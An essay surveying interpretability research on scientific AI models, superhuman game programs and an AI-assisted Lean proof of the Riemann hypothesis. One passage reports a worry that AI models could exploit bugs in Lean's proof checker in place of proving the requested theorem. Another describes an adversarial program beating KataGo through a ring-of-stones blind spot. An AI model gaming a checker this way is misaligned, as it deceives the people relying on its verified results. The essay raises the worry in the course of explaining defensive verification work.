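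Models of matter are a fairer test because they do not learn from people's photographs or articles, but human choices still shape their data. Many of the materials models learned from energies calculated with density functional theory, an approximate method based on quantum mechanics, so they could agree partly because they learned the same approximation. Their inputs are also already divided into atoms, so the models did not have to discover that matter consists of atoms, and the string notation records bonds as chemists understand them.

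Proteins provide the strongest counter-evidence, because evolution produced their sequences and the regularities in them do not come from human descriptions. Edamadaka and colleagues found that protein sequence models and structure models were nearly twice as similar to each other as the best-matched pair of small-molecule models with different inputs. A protein's sequence largely determines how it folds, so both kinds of model have a common cause to detect. However, some of the models were trained on both sequences and structures, so not every pair was independent.

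If the world drives convergence, models trained on separate datasets should become more alike as those datasets grow and become more varied. If shared data drives it, the training set should continue to determine which models resemble each other. Today's materials models fit the second prediction. Edamadaka and colleagues found that models trained on different datasets often contain different information, though they expect more varied data to change this.

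### Agreement on something nobody recognises

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that similarity between models does not establish what their representations are about. Two models might have similar representations because both rely on the same accidental correlation.

Models might also match on a real regularity that no person has described. For example, two networks that both stored the scrambled oscillator would score a perfect 1 on neighbour overlap and on CKA, and neither score would show that their variables were unfamiliar. Likewise, Edamadaka and colleagues estimate that models need about ten numbers to represent a varied set of materials, but the estimate does not identify those numbers, which may include familiar quantities such as density as well as quantities with no name.

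Convergence could still make such concepts easier to study. Quanta Magazine reports that in 2025 researchers developed a way to translate one language model's representations of sentences into another's. If scientific models were similar enough for this to work, a researcher who had learned to interpret one model could apply that knowledge to the others. But measures of similarity would not help the researcher interpret the first model.

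## Looking for known and unknown concepts inside scientific models

To interpret a single model, researchers have to compare its internal activity with something they already understand. Proteins are a good place to start because biologists have spent decades labelling their parts. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by filling in hidden amino acids. It never receives the biologists' labels, so any match between its features and those labels must come from the sequences.

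### Matching features to a protein database

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) examined a small version of ESM-2, a widely used protein language model. Each of the model's six layers describes every amino acid with 320 numbers, which sparse autoencoders expanded into 10,240 features. Simon and Zou compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database that records, for example, binding sites and types of domain (a section of a protein with its own structure or function).

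Simon and Zou measured each match with an F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Precision, *P*, is the share of a feature's activations that fall inside the labelled region, and recall, *R*, is the share of the labelled region where the feature activates. One feature activated at only two positions in a type of domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011, so its F1 score would have been about 0.02. They therefore counted a domain as found if the feature activated anywhere inside it, which raised the score to 1. This change is reasonable because many features are more specific than the database's labels, but it means that a feature can match a domain while representing only a small part of it.

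A feature counted as a match if it scored above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

| | Single neurons | Autoencoder features | Features after scrambling the model's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 320 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Most matches in any layer | 46 | 2,548 | 0 |
| Swiss-Prot concepts matched | 15 | 143 | 0 |

The second row exaggerates the autoencoder's advantage, because it had 32 times as many chances to match. In the best layer, 14 per cent of neurons matched, compared with 25 per cent of the autoencoder's features. The rise from 15 concepts to 143 is better evidence that the autoencoder separates concepts that single neurons mix. The scrambled model still had hundreds of features for individual amino acids, which are present in the input, but none for anything more complex. The matches to more complex concepts therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned.

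Simon and Zou also tested whether the model uses some of these features. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features tracked this pattern. Strengthening them at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Strengthening features for glycine in general affected only the position where they were strengthened.

Even so, fewer than 20 per cent of the features across all layers matched a Swiss-Prot concept, and two-thirds of the concepts had no matching feature. These figures probably overstate the overlap with human concepts, since Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one that best matched the database.

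### A genome model and a weather model

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, learns to predict the next base in DNA from all domains of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports internal features for the boundaries of coding regions, elements of protein structure, and prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. According to *Interpreting Evo 2*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, the researchers focused on layer 26 of 32 because they had found the most interesting biological features there on first inspection. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* later tested Evo 2 more systematically and found autoencoder features more interpretable than the raw representation in 42 of 55 comparisons.

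The label "prophage" describes its feature only loosely. The feature also activates on spacers, the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. It still activated when Evo 2's developers replaced the spacers with scrambled sequences, which contain no viral DNA, so it must respond partly to a sequence's surroundings.

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the same feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. The feature picked out the prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or activated in the wrong places. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored 0.636. A classifier trained on Evo 2's representation with labelled examples scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored about 0.79. The feature contains information about prophages, but it detects them less reliably than the examples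 in the original paper might suggest.

With weather models, researchers can run a different check by altering a feature and seeing whether the forecast still obeys the laws of physics. Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on GraphCast's middle layer. One feature tracked tropical cyclones in every major ocean basin with an F1 score of 0.48, while the best single neuron scored 0.01.

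MacMillan and Ouellette then strengthened or weakened this feature while GraphCast forecast Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. The predicted storm strengthened or weakened with the feature but kept roughly the same path. For moderate changes, wind speed and air pressure stayed in the balance that physics requires around a hurricane. When the feature was increased by 50 per cent, the largest increase tested, the storm grew without limit. They acknowledge that the balance may show how well later layers repair a disturbance rather than how much physics the feature contains.

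Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although GraphCast's data include no measure of ice. The model may infer the ice from its effects on the atmosphere. But the evidence is only a correlation, and anything else near the poles with the same seasonal cycle would match the features equally well. Features from an untrained GraphCast also had daily and seasonal cycles, so a cycle alone is not evidence that the model has learned anything.

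### A helix of neutrons and protons

In these examples, researchers looked for one feature per concept. A network can also encode a theory in the overall arrangement of its internal numbers. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the number of protons, *Z*, and neutrons, *N*. The most important property was the binding energy, which is the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. Physicists have had an approximate formula for it since 1935. With *A* = *N* + *Z*, it is

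*E* = *a*ᵥ*A* − *a*ₛ*A*^(2/3) − *a*꜀(*Z*² − *Z*)/*A*^(1/3) − *a*ₐ(*N* − *Z*)²/*A* + δ.

The first term, the volume term, grows with the size of the nucleus. The fourth, the asymmetry term, lowers the energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons differ. For 26 protons and 30 neutrons, (*N* − *Z*)²/*A* is 16/56, or 0.29. For 20 protons and 36 neutrons it is 256/56, or 4.57, so the reduction is 16 times as large. The last term, δ, depends on whether *N* and *Z* are even or odd.

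The network received each proton or neutron number as a separate token, so it had to learn their order from the data, just as the orbit transformer had to with its position bins. When Kitouni and colleagues plotted the tokens after training, along the three directions in which they varied most, the tokens lay in numerical order along a helix. Proton numbers also separated into even and odd. Stretching the helix shifted all the predicted energies by a constant amount, much as the volume term would. Widening it made the energy fall off more sharply on either side of its peak, which Kitouni and colleagues linked, more tentatively, to the asymmetry term.

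This method of plotting can produce wave-like patterns from data that contain none. Kitouni and colleagues respond that these directions are not an accident of the plot, because a small number of them preserve most of the network's accuracy. They also trained a network on the formula's output and found a similar spiral.

That comparison supports the link to known theory, but it also limits what we can learn from the helix. Real nuclei depart from the formula in ways physicists have not fully explained. Anything the network learned about those departures would be in the differences between the two spirals, or in directions the plots leave out. The helix was also much easier to interpret because physicists already had the formula. Without it, someone who stretched the helix would have seen the energies shift, but would have had no volume term to compare the shift with.

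### What an unmatched feature might be

A feature that matches no label could be noise, an artefact, a known concept that the database lacks, or something new.

Some features are clearly artefacts of the model's design. GraphCast calculates on a mesh of 40,962 points, some with longer-range connections than others. MacMillan and Ouellette found features whose activations followed the pattern of the mesh, often regardless of the weather.

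The autoencoder can also produce artefacts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same GraphCast layer, changing only the random seed. The best cyclone feature had a typical F1 score of 0.51 in one and 0.35 in another. Its lead over the next-best feature ranged from 0.03 to 0.31, so some autoencoders produced one dominant cyclone feature and others divided the same information among several. Across the autoencoders, several features carried information about a cyclone's position, and a smaller group also tracked its pressure pattern. In deeper layers, the leading feature matched the cyclone's position six hours later better than its current position, as expected in a network that computes a forecast. According to *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026), the standard autoencoder's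 simple mathematical form causes features that never activate, duplicate one another or mix several physical mechanisms.

A feature that matches no known human concept is therefore weak evidence of an alien one if it disappears when someone retrains the autoencoder. A feature that matches cyclones but disappears on retraining is also weak evidence that the model has a single internal unit for them.

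Noise is a less likely explanation for most of the protein features. Simon and Zou gave a language model examples of proteins that activated a feature strongly, weakly or not at all, and asked it to describe the feature. They then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would activate on other proteins. Across about 1,200 features, the typical correlation between prediction and result was 0.72, and it was nearly the same whether or not the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. One unmatched feature detected a type of helix that biologists know but Swiss-Prot does not label. However, the test left out features that rarely activated strongly, where noise might be more common. The language model also received each protein's name and family, so it could have predicted activation without identifying the exact pattern.

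Databases have gaps. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 the main collection of short functional patterns in the proteins of plants, animals and fungi had only about 350 entries. Simon and Zou found a feature that activated on the Nudix box, a known pattern in certain enzymes, and also on one protein that wasn't labeled as having it. Another database confirmed that the protein has a Nudix box, so the model's apparent mistake was due to a missing label.

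Such cases may not be typical. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed by hand all 305 regions that at least two genome models had flagged as prophages but that were missing from the reference list. They classed 22 as likely prophages and another 92 as possible ones. Most of the rest had only weak signs of viral origin or were other kinds of mobile DNA, and a few were unlikely to be viral. If this sample is representative, most apparent errors do not come from missing labels, although many involve DNA that resembles the target.

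Researchers need an experiment to confirm a new finding, because it won't be in any database. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examined a model that predicts how well small antibodies withstand heat. Some features corresponded to known stabilising parts, while others pointed to amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. Those links remain unconfirmed until a laboratory changes the amino acids and measures the melting temperature. If confirmed, they would be new facts about a familiar property, since heat stability and amino acids are both established concepts.

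### From model features to a blood test

Goodfire and the company Prima Mente took a finding of this kind further. Prima Mente trained its seven-billion-parameter model, Pleiades, on human DNA and on methylation, a chemical marking that helps control genes. It then trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from Pleiades's representations of DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. The classifier's training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

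In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire describes using a sparse autoencoder to find what the classifier relied on. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to the disease.

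This led to a claim they could test without Pleiades. They built a much simpler classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length, chosen from 2,478 candidates, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. The table gives the probability that each classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so 0.5 is chance.

| Measurements used | Score | 95 per cent confidence interval |
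|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The result is some evidence that fragment length carries information about Alzheimer's disease, since the interval in the first row just excludes chance. With only 25 people, the intervals overlap too widely to show that length is a better marker than methylation. Goodfire also acknowledges that length might reflect something other than the disease, such as a difference in how the data were collected. The combined classifier did no better than chance on patients with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it does not simply detect brain degeneration. However, the same result could arise if the Alzheimer's samples had an unnoticed bias that the Parkinson's samples lacked.

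Goodfire's promotional page, *Life Sciences*, calls this the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering such a model. Its research report more cautiously describes an early proof of concept that needs larger and more varied patient groups. The trade publication GEN reports that Prima Mente is running studies that follow people over time.

The case is also weaker evidence for alien concepts than it might seem, because fragment length is a familiar quantity that researchers already use to look for early signs of cancer. Pleiades even represented certain lengths distinctively, including 167 base pairs, the length of the DNA wrapped around one protein spool in a cell's nucleus plus its connecting strand. The model drew attention to an uninvestigated connection between two things people already had words for.

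### Two algorithms for the same sum

Researchers can disagree about how a network works even when they completely understand its task. Modular addition is ordinary addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so with 12 hours, 10 + 3 = 1. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on modular addition placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles. They described this in terms of Fourier components, which are sines and cosines of different frequencies.

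With 12 numbers, each number *n* has an angle of 30*n* degrees. The network stores 10 as the cosine and sine of 300 degrees, (0.5, −0.87), and 3 as those of 90 degrees, (0, 1). It adds the angles using the standard formulas from trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30 degrees, the position of 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the Clock algorithm.

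They found that very similar networks often use another method, which they named Pizza. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers, here (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to determine which line the midpoint lies on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

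| Sum | Answer | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Pizza: distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 30° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 240° | None | 0 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | 300° | None | 0 |

The last two rows show the weakness of Pizza. When two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, whatever their sum. Real networks reduce the problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so a pair on opposite sides of one circle is closer together on another.

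Zhong and colleagues used addition that wraps around to 0 at 59. Both kinds of network stored the numbers in circles, so examining only the stored numbers would not have distinguished them. Only the Pizza networks were less confident when adding numbers far apart on the circle. In one network without the usual attention mechanism, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs, and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. Someone who had tested only the Clock formula might have accepted it as a fair description. Other networks used neither method, and some ran several imperfect copies of Pizza at once.

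A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that the two algorithms are versions of a single one. It relates both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, remainders can be used to add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock. Divided by 3, the two numbers leave 1 and 0, so their sum leaves 1. Divided by 4, they leave 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so their sum leaves 1 again. Only 1, among the numbers from 0 to 11, leaves 1 in both cases, so the answer is 1. Because 59 is prime, the networks can do this only approximately. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups favour. Clock and Pizza share this general plan but differ in their detailed steps, so the two accounts are compatible.

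Researchers disagree more sharply about how networks learn to combine permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing two in a row always gives another of the 120. In the standard task, described in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), a network learns the results for 40 per cent of the 14,400 possible pairs and has to work out the rest. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks do this with group representations, which are grids of numbers that multiply in the same way as the rearrangements combine. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reverse-engineered networks with one hidden layer and found that they relied on cosets instead.

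A coset here is a set of rearrangements that share some property, such as moving the first object to fifth place. Suppose one rearrangement moves the object in first place to third, and the next moves whatever is in third place to fifth. Together they move the first object to fifth place, which leaves 24 of the 120 possible answers. Tracking a second object leaves six, a third leaves two, and a fourth leaves one.

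Part of the disagreement may arise because the two accounts overlap mathematically. One can write a rearrangement as a grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row five, column one if the rearrangement moves the first object to fifth place. Multiplying two such grids combines the rearrangements, and each 1 also identifies a coset. Evidence that a model uses the grids can therefore look like evidence that it uses cosets, and vice versa, unless a researcher finds a prediction on which the two accounts differ.

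These networks are tiny, and people know exactly which rule each one has to learn. GraphCast has nearly 37 million parameters, and meteorologists have no agreed list of the ways a network might forecast a cyclone. An explanation that fits most of such a model's behaviour could still be wrong, as the Clock formula was for the Pizza network. But nobody had described the Pizza method before, and Zhong and colleagues could still explain it with a circle and a midpoint, so it is a small example of a machine finding an unfamiliar procedure that people can learn.

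## Systems that outperform experts in games, proofs and instrument design

The Pizza networks only did simple sums. Programs that outperform experts are a harder test of whether people can follow a machine's concepts. Such a program may just calculate further, or it may rely on regularities that the experts have missed.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result, and a search program uses both to explore promising continuations. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it could not have picked up human chess concepts by imitation.

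McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for these concepts. They took many of their definitions from Stockfish, a conventional chess program that scored positions with human-written rules, such as those for king safety. They then tested whether they could read each concept from each layer of the network at many stages of training. Many concepts became readable, and much of the change came in the first tens of thousands of training steps, out of a million.

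AlphaZero picked up chess concepts in an order that a chess teacher would recognize. Material, the total value of a player's pieces, influenced its evaluations early. When the researchers predicted those evaluations from the number of each type of piece, the relative values settled close to the ones in chess manuals, where a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. The mobility of the pieces and the safety of the king became important later. AlphaZero's openings developed differently from those of human players, who started with a few first moves and added others over the centuries. It tried nearly every first move early on and then narrowed its choices.

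Some of these matches are weaker evidence than others that AlphaZero learned human concepts. A linear probe can calculate material directly from the board, so finding it inside the network shows little. Finding checkmate threats is stronger evidence because they depend on how several pieces interact. As in the orbit experiments, the probes found only what researchers tested for, so they could not reveal any concepts AlphaZero had learned beyond those of human chess.

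### Teaching unfamiliar concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe a search for that additional knowledge in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They started from positions in which AlphaZero's search had preferred one continuation and rejected another. Let *z*⁺ be the network's activity along the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ its activity along the rejected one. They looked for a vector *v* that scored the preferred continuation higher, *v*·*z*⁺ > *v*·*z*⁻, in every position in a group. The method favoured vectors with few nonzero entries.

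Suppose the activity consists of three numbers. In one position, it is (5, 2, 1) for the preferred continuation and (3, 2, 4) for the rejected one. In another, it is (4, 6, 0) for the preferred continuation and (2, 5, 1) for the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) scores the preferred continuation higher both times, 5 against 3 and 4 against 2. The vector (0, 1, 0) fails in the first position because it scores both continuations 2. The first vector is therefore a candidate for a concept that AlphaZero uses to choose between plans, although the calculation provides no name for it.

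This procedure produces many candidate concepts, so the researchers applied two filters. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet choose the right moves in positions typical of a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if the earlier version improved. Second, they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on games between strong human players, and kept a concept if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than the same number of patterns from human games did.

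The "teachability" filter uses a student with the same design as the teacher, so passing it does not mean that a person could learn the concept. The "novelty" filter selects concepts that are more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, but a grandmaster might still know such a concept and rarely use it.

The researchers therefore also tried to teach the concepts to four leading grandmasters. Each first solved a set of puzzles based on several concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to a second set, and finally solved a third. The researchers taught only by example, without naming or defining the concepts. All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the third set than in the first, though the size of the improvement varied.

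Each player attempted only about a dozen puzzles in each set. If a player had a 40 per cent chance of solving any puzzle and learned nothing, scores on two sets of 12 would typically differ by about 20 percentage points through luck. The chance of all four players improving by luck is at most one in 16. The study also had no control group. Grandmasters who practised on the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions might have improved too, for instance by realising that the answer was usually a surprising move.

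Even so, this is one of the few experiments that directly test whether people can learn concepts from a stronger machine. It gives some evidence that the best players in the world can, but none about ordinary players. The researchers could discuss the example positions in standard chess terms, such as control of space and piece placement. This suggests that AlphaZero may often weigh familiar considerations differently, rather than use ones that players have never noticed.

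### What Go players learned, and what a Go program missed

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was so unusual that some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human professional playing it at about one in 10,000. Professionals later explained the move in ordinary terms, as a way of gaining influence over the centre of the board.

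In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a modern Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades but rose after AlphaGo. Players also left known sequences more often, and their new moves were better than before.

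These players might have memorised the machine's moves. An earlier conference paper, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), linked the improvement to the release of open-source programs that let players inspect a machine's evaluations and planned continuations. Seeing only AlphaGo's moves seemed to have much less effect. This fits better with players understanding the moves than copying them, but it is not conclusive. Both studies also used a Go program to measure the quality of play, so a player who adopted that program's preferences would score well even where the program was wrong.

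Go programs sometimes make serious mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays better than any person. In the most successful attack, it led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Human players learned the attack and used it to win without a computer's help.

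A Go player would say the ring was not "alive", meaning the opponent could capture it. KataGo's equivalent of this concept agreed with the human one in nearly every position from normal games but failed for rings. The first section described the same danger for the concept of a patient's health, and KataGo shows that superhuman performance does not remove it.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

A gravitational wave passing through the Earth slightly stretches space in one direction and squeezes it in another. The American observatory LIGO detects this by splitting a laser beam, sending the halves down two arms four kilometres long and recombining them. A typical wave changes the length of an arm by only a few thousandths of the width of a proton, so the arrangement of mirrors and lasers has to suppress noise extremely well.

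In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025) used a program called Urania to search for better detector designs. The search starts with a large grid of lasers, mirrors, beam splitters and other components, each with adjustable settings. A mirror that reflects no light has no effect, so the program can add or remove mirrors by gradually changing their reflectivity. A simulator calculates how strongly noise would hide a gravitational wave at each frequency. The program then adjusts all the settings in the direction that reduces the noise, and repeats the process from many random starting points. Afterwards, the researchers removed components that made no difference.

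The search found dozens of designs that outperformed the researchers' reference design, a planned LIGO upgrade called Voyager, and the team published 50 of the best in an online "zoo". With the largest improvement, a detector could observe its target in a volume of the universe about 50 times as large. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so it would detect the target from about 3.7 times as far away. These results come from simulations, and each design targets a particular range of frequencies.

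In *AI Comes Up with Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* (2025), the journalist Anil Ananthaswamy describes how physicists reacted to such designs. Rana Adhikari, a physicist on the team, found the early ones incomprehensible, with none of the symmetry that a human designer would aim for. After months of work, the team understood that one design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the detector. The ring reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in practice. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive if it had used this idea from the start.

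That design looked alien but was new only in how it combined known ideas. Krenn and colleagues have explained some of the others in the same way, but not all of them. The unexplained designs are not strong evidence of alien concepts, because Urania's search did not favor designs that people could understand. Urania also had no concepts of its own in the sense that AlphaZero does. People supplied the components and the physics, and the program only adjusted numbers, so any new concept would have to come from the people who studied the result.

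In the 2010s, Krenn wrote a program called MELVIN that combined optical components at random to find experiments that produce particular quantum states. He did not at first understand why one of its solutions worked. The solution overlapped the paths of photons from different crystals so that no measurement could reveal which crystal had produced them. Physicists had done related experiments in the early 1990s, but nobody had used the effect to create complex entangled states, in which several particles share a single quantum state. Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2017) generalised the idea and named it in *Entanglement by Path Identity*, so other physicists could then use it without the program.

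### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number *x* has a probability of 1/ln *x* of being prime. Adding these probabilities up to *n* gives an estimate of how many primes there are in that range. The hypothesis implies that the true number never differs from this estimate by much more than √*n*. When *n* is a million, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498. The difference is about 129, well below √*n*, which is 1,000.

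On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about primes in sequences such as the numbers ending in 7. The proof came without a paper and consisted of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

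The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses ingredients with familiar names. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard arithmetic estimate and two well-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from it. Those two steps rest on the old idea that the error in a suitable count of primes behaves like a sum of waves, one for each zero of the Riemann zeta function. The hypothesis holds if no wave grows faster than √*x*. A zero in the wrong place might produce a wave that grew like *x*^0.6, which is 100 times as large as √*x* when *x* is 10²⁰.

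The arithmetic estimate puts an upper limit, barely above √*x*, on certain combinations of these errors. The analysis then shows that a misplaced zero on one side of a central line would produce a growing wave whose peaks eventually exceed this limit. This rules out misplaced zeros on that side, and a known mirror symmetry rules them out on the other. The argument needs no lower limit because a growing wave always has peaks as well as troughs.

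The way the proof obtains the estimate is unfamiliar. It uses theta lifts, a standard construction that turns a highly symmetric function into another function with different symmetries. Mathematicians normally use one or a few theta lifts, but this proof chains together about √*x* of them, or about 1,000 when *x* is a million. It combines them with other established tools, including Galois representations, which describe the symmetries of solutions to equations. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's assessment that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

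Even so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, number theorists could not make sense of the outline in Alpöge's announcement, and one said that only the Lean proof made it worth taking seriously. But the outline was largely a person's hurried account of work he had not fully mastered, so its obscurity is poor evidence that Claude's ideas were alien. Quanta Magazine also notes that the result seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent results by AI.

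People have since explained parts of the proof quickly, with help from AI. Rubinstein (2026) worked with three AI systems on a guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, releasing a 164-page version on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. The longer version reduces the hard estimate to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but does not prove any of them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians filled a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk on the subject. The next day, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that leaves the central arithmetic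 bound unproved.

Two weeks were therefore enough to produce readable accounts of how the estimate leads to the hypothesis, but not of why the estimate is true. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas. The rapid shortening suggests that much of the original length was unnecessary, although 76,000 lines of Lean are still not an explanation. The thirteen hypotheses are more encouraging for legibility, because if people can state in classical terms everything that remains to be explained, the proof may not need a new vocabulary, even if it needs many new intermediate objects.

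### Certainty without understanding

In 1903, the American mathematician Frank Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two numbers, but the multiplication doesn't show how Cole found them or why 2⁶⁷ − 1 has these factors. A Lean proof can also be checked without being understood, on a much larger scale. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. This check doesn't involve the proof's overall strategy, so the person running it doesn't need to understand that strategy.

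People still have to understand what Lean has proved. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds the day after its release. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's shared mathematical library. The code compiled, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted every step.

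The last test guards against mistakes in the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding such mistakes in 2026, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner had therefore written a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. It was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

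Software can check a long formal proof far faster than a person can read it. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker finished the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein reports that the theorems depend on 1,484,729 separate definitions and results. A person who read one a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than 12 years to read them all.

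On the same day, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, released a proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had studied it for months and thought it looked good. Torres reports that it was 940 pages long and that, about eight hours after releasing it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Unlike Alpöge's proof, which experts could be sure of before anyone could read it, Masullo's was readable, but experts could not be sure it was correct.

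A readable proof may also fail to explain the computer-checked proof that accompanies it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen later showed that the accompanying Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A mathematician who studied the paper would therefore learn a different argument from the one the computer had checked. A readable explanation of any machine's internal method could differ from the actual method in the same way.

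In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. The first two prove that a smooth fluid flow can break down in finite time without any outside force acting on it.

| Result | Form of the proof on 20 November 2026 | What people could follow |
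|---|---|---|
| Breakdown in the Euler equations (fluid without friction) | Human-readable paper and Lean | The written proof |
| Breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations (fluid with friction) | Rough paper and Lean | The general strategy, which experts had expected |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | Lean only | The main areas of mathematics it draws on |

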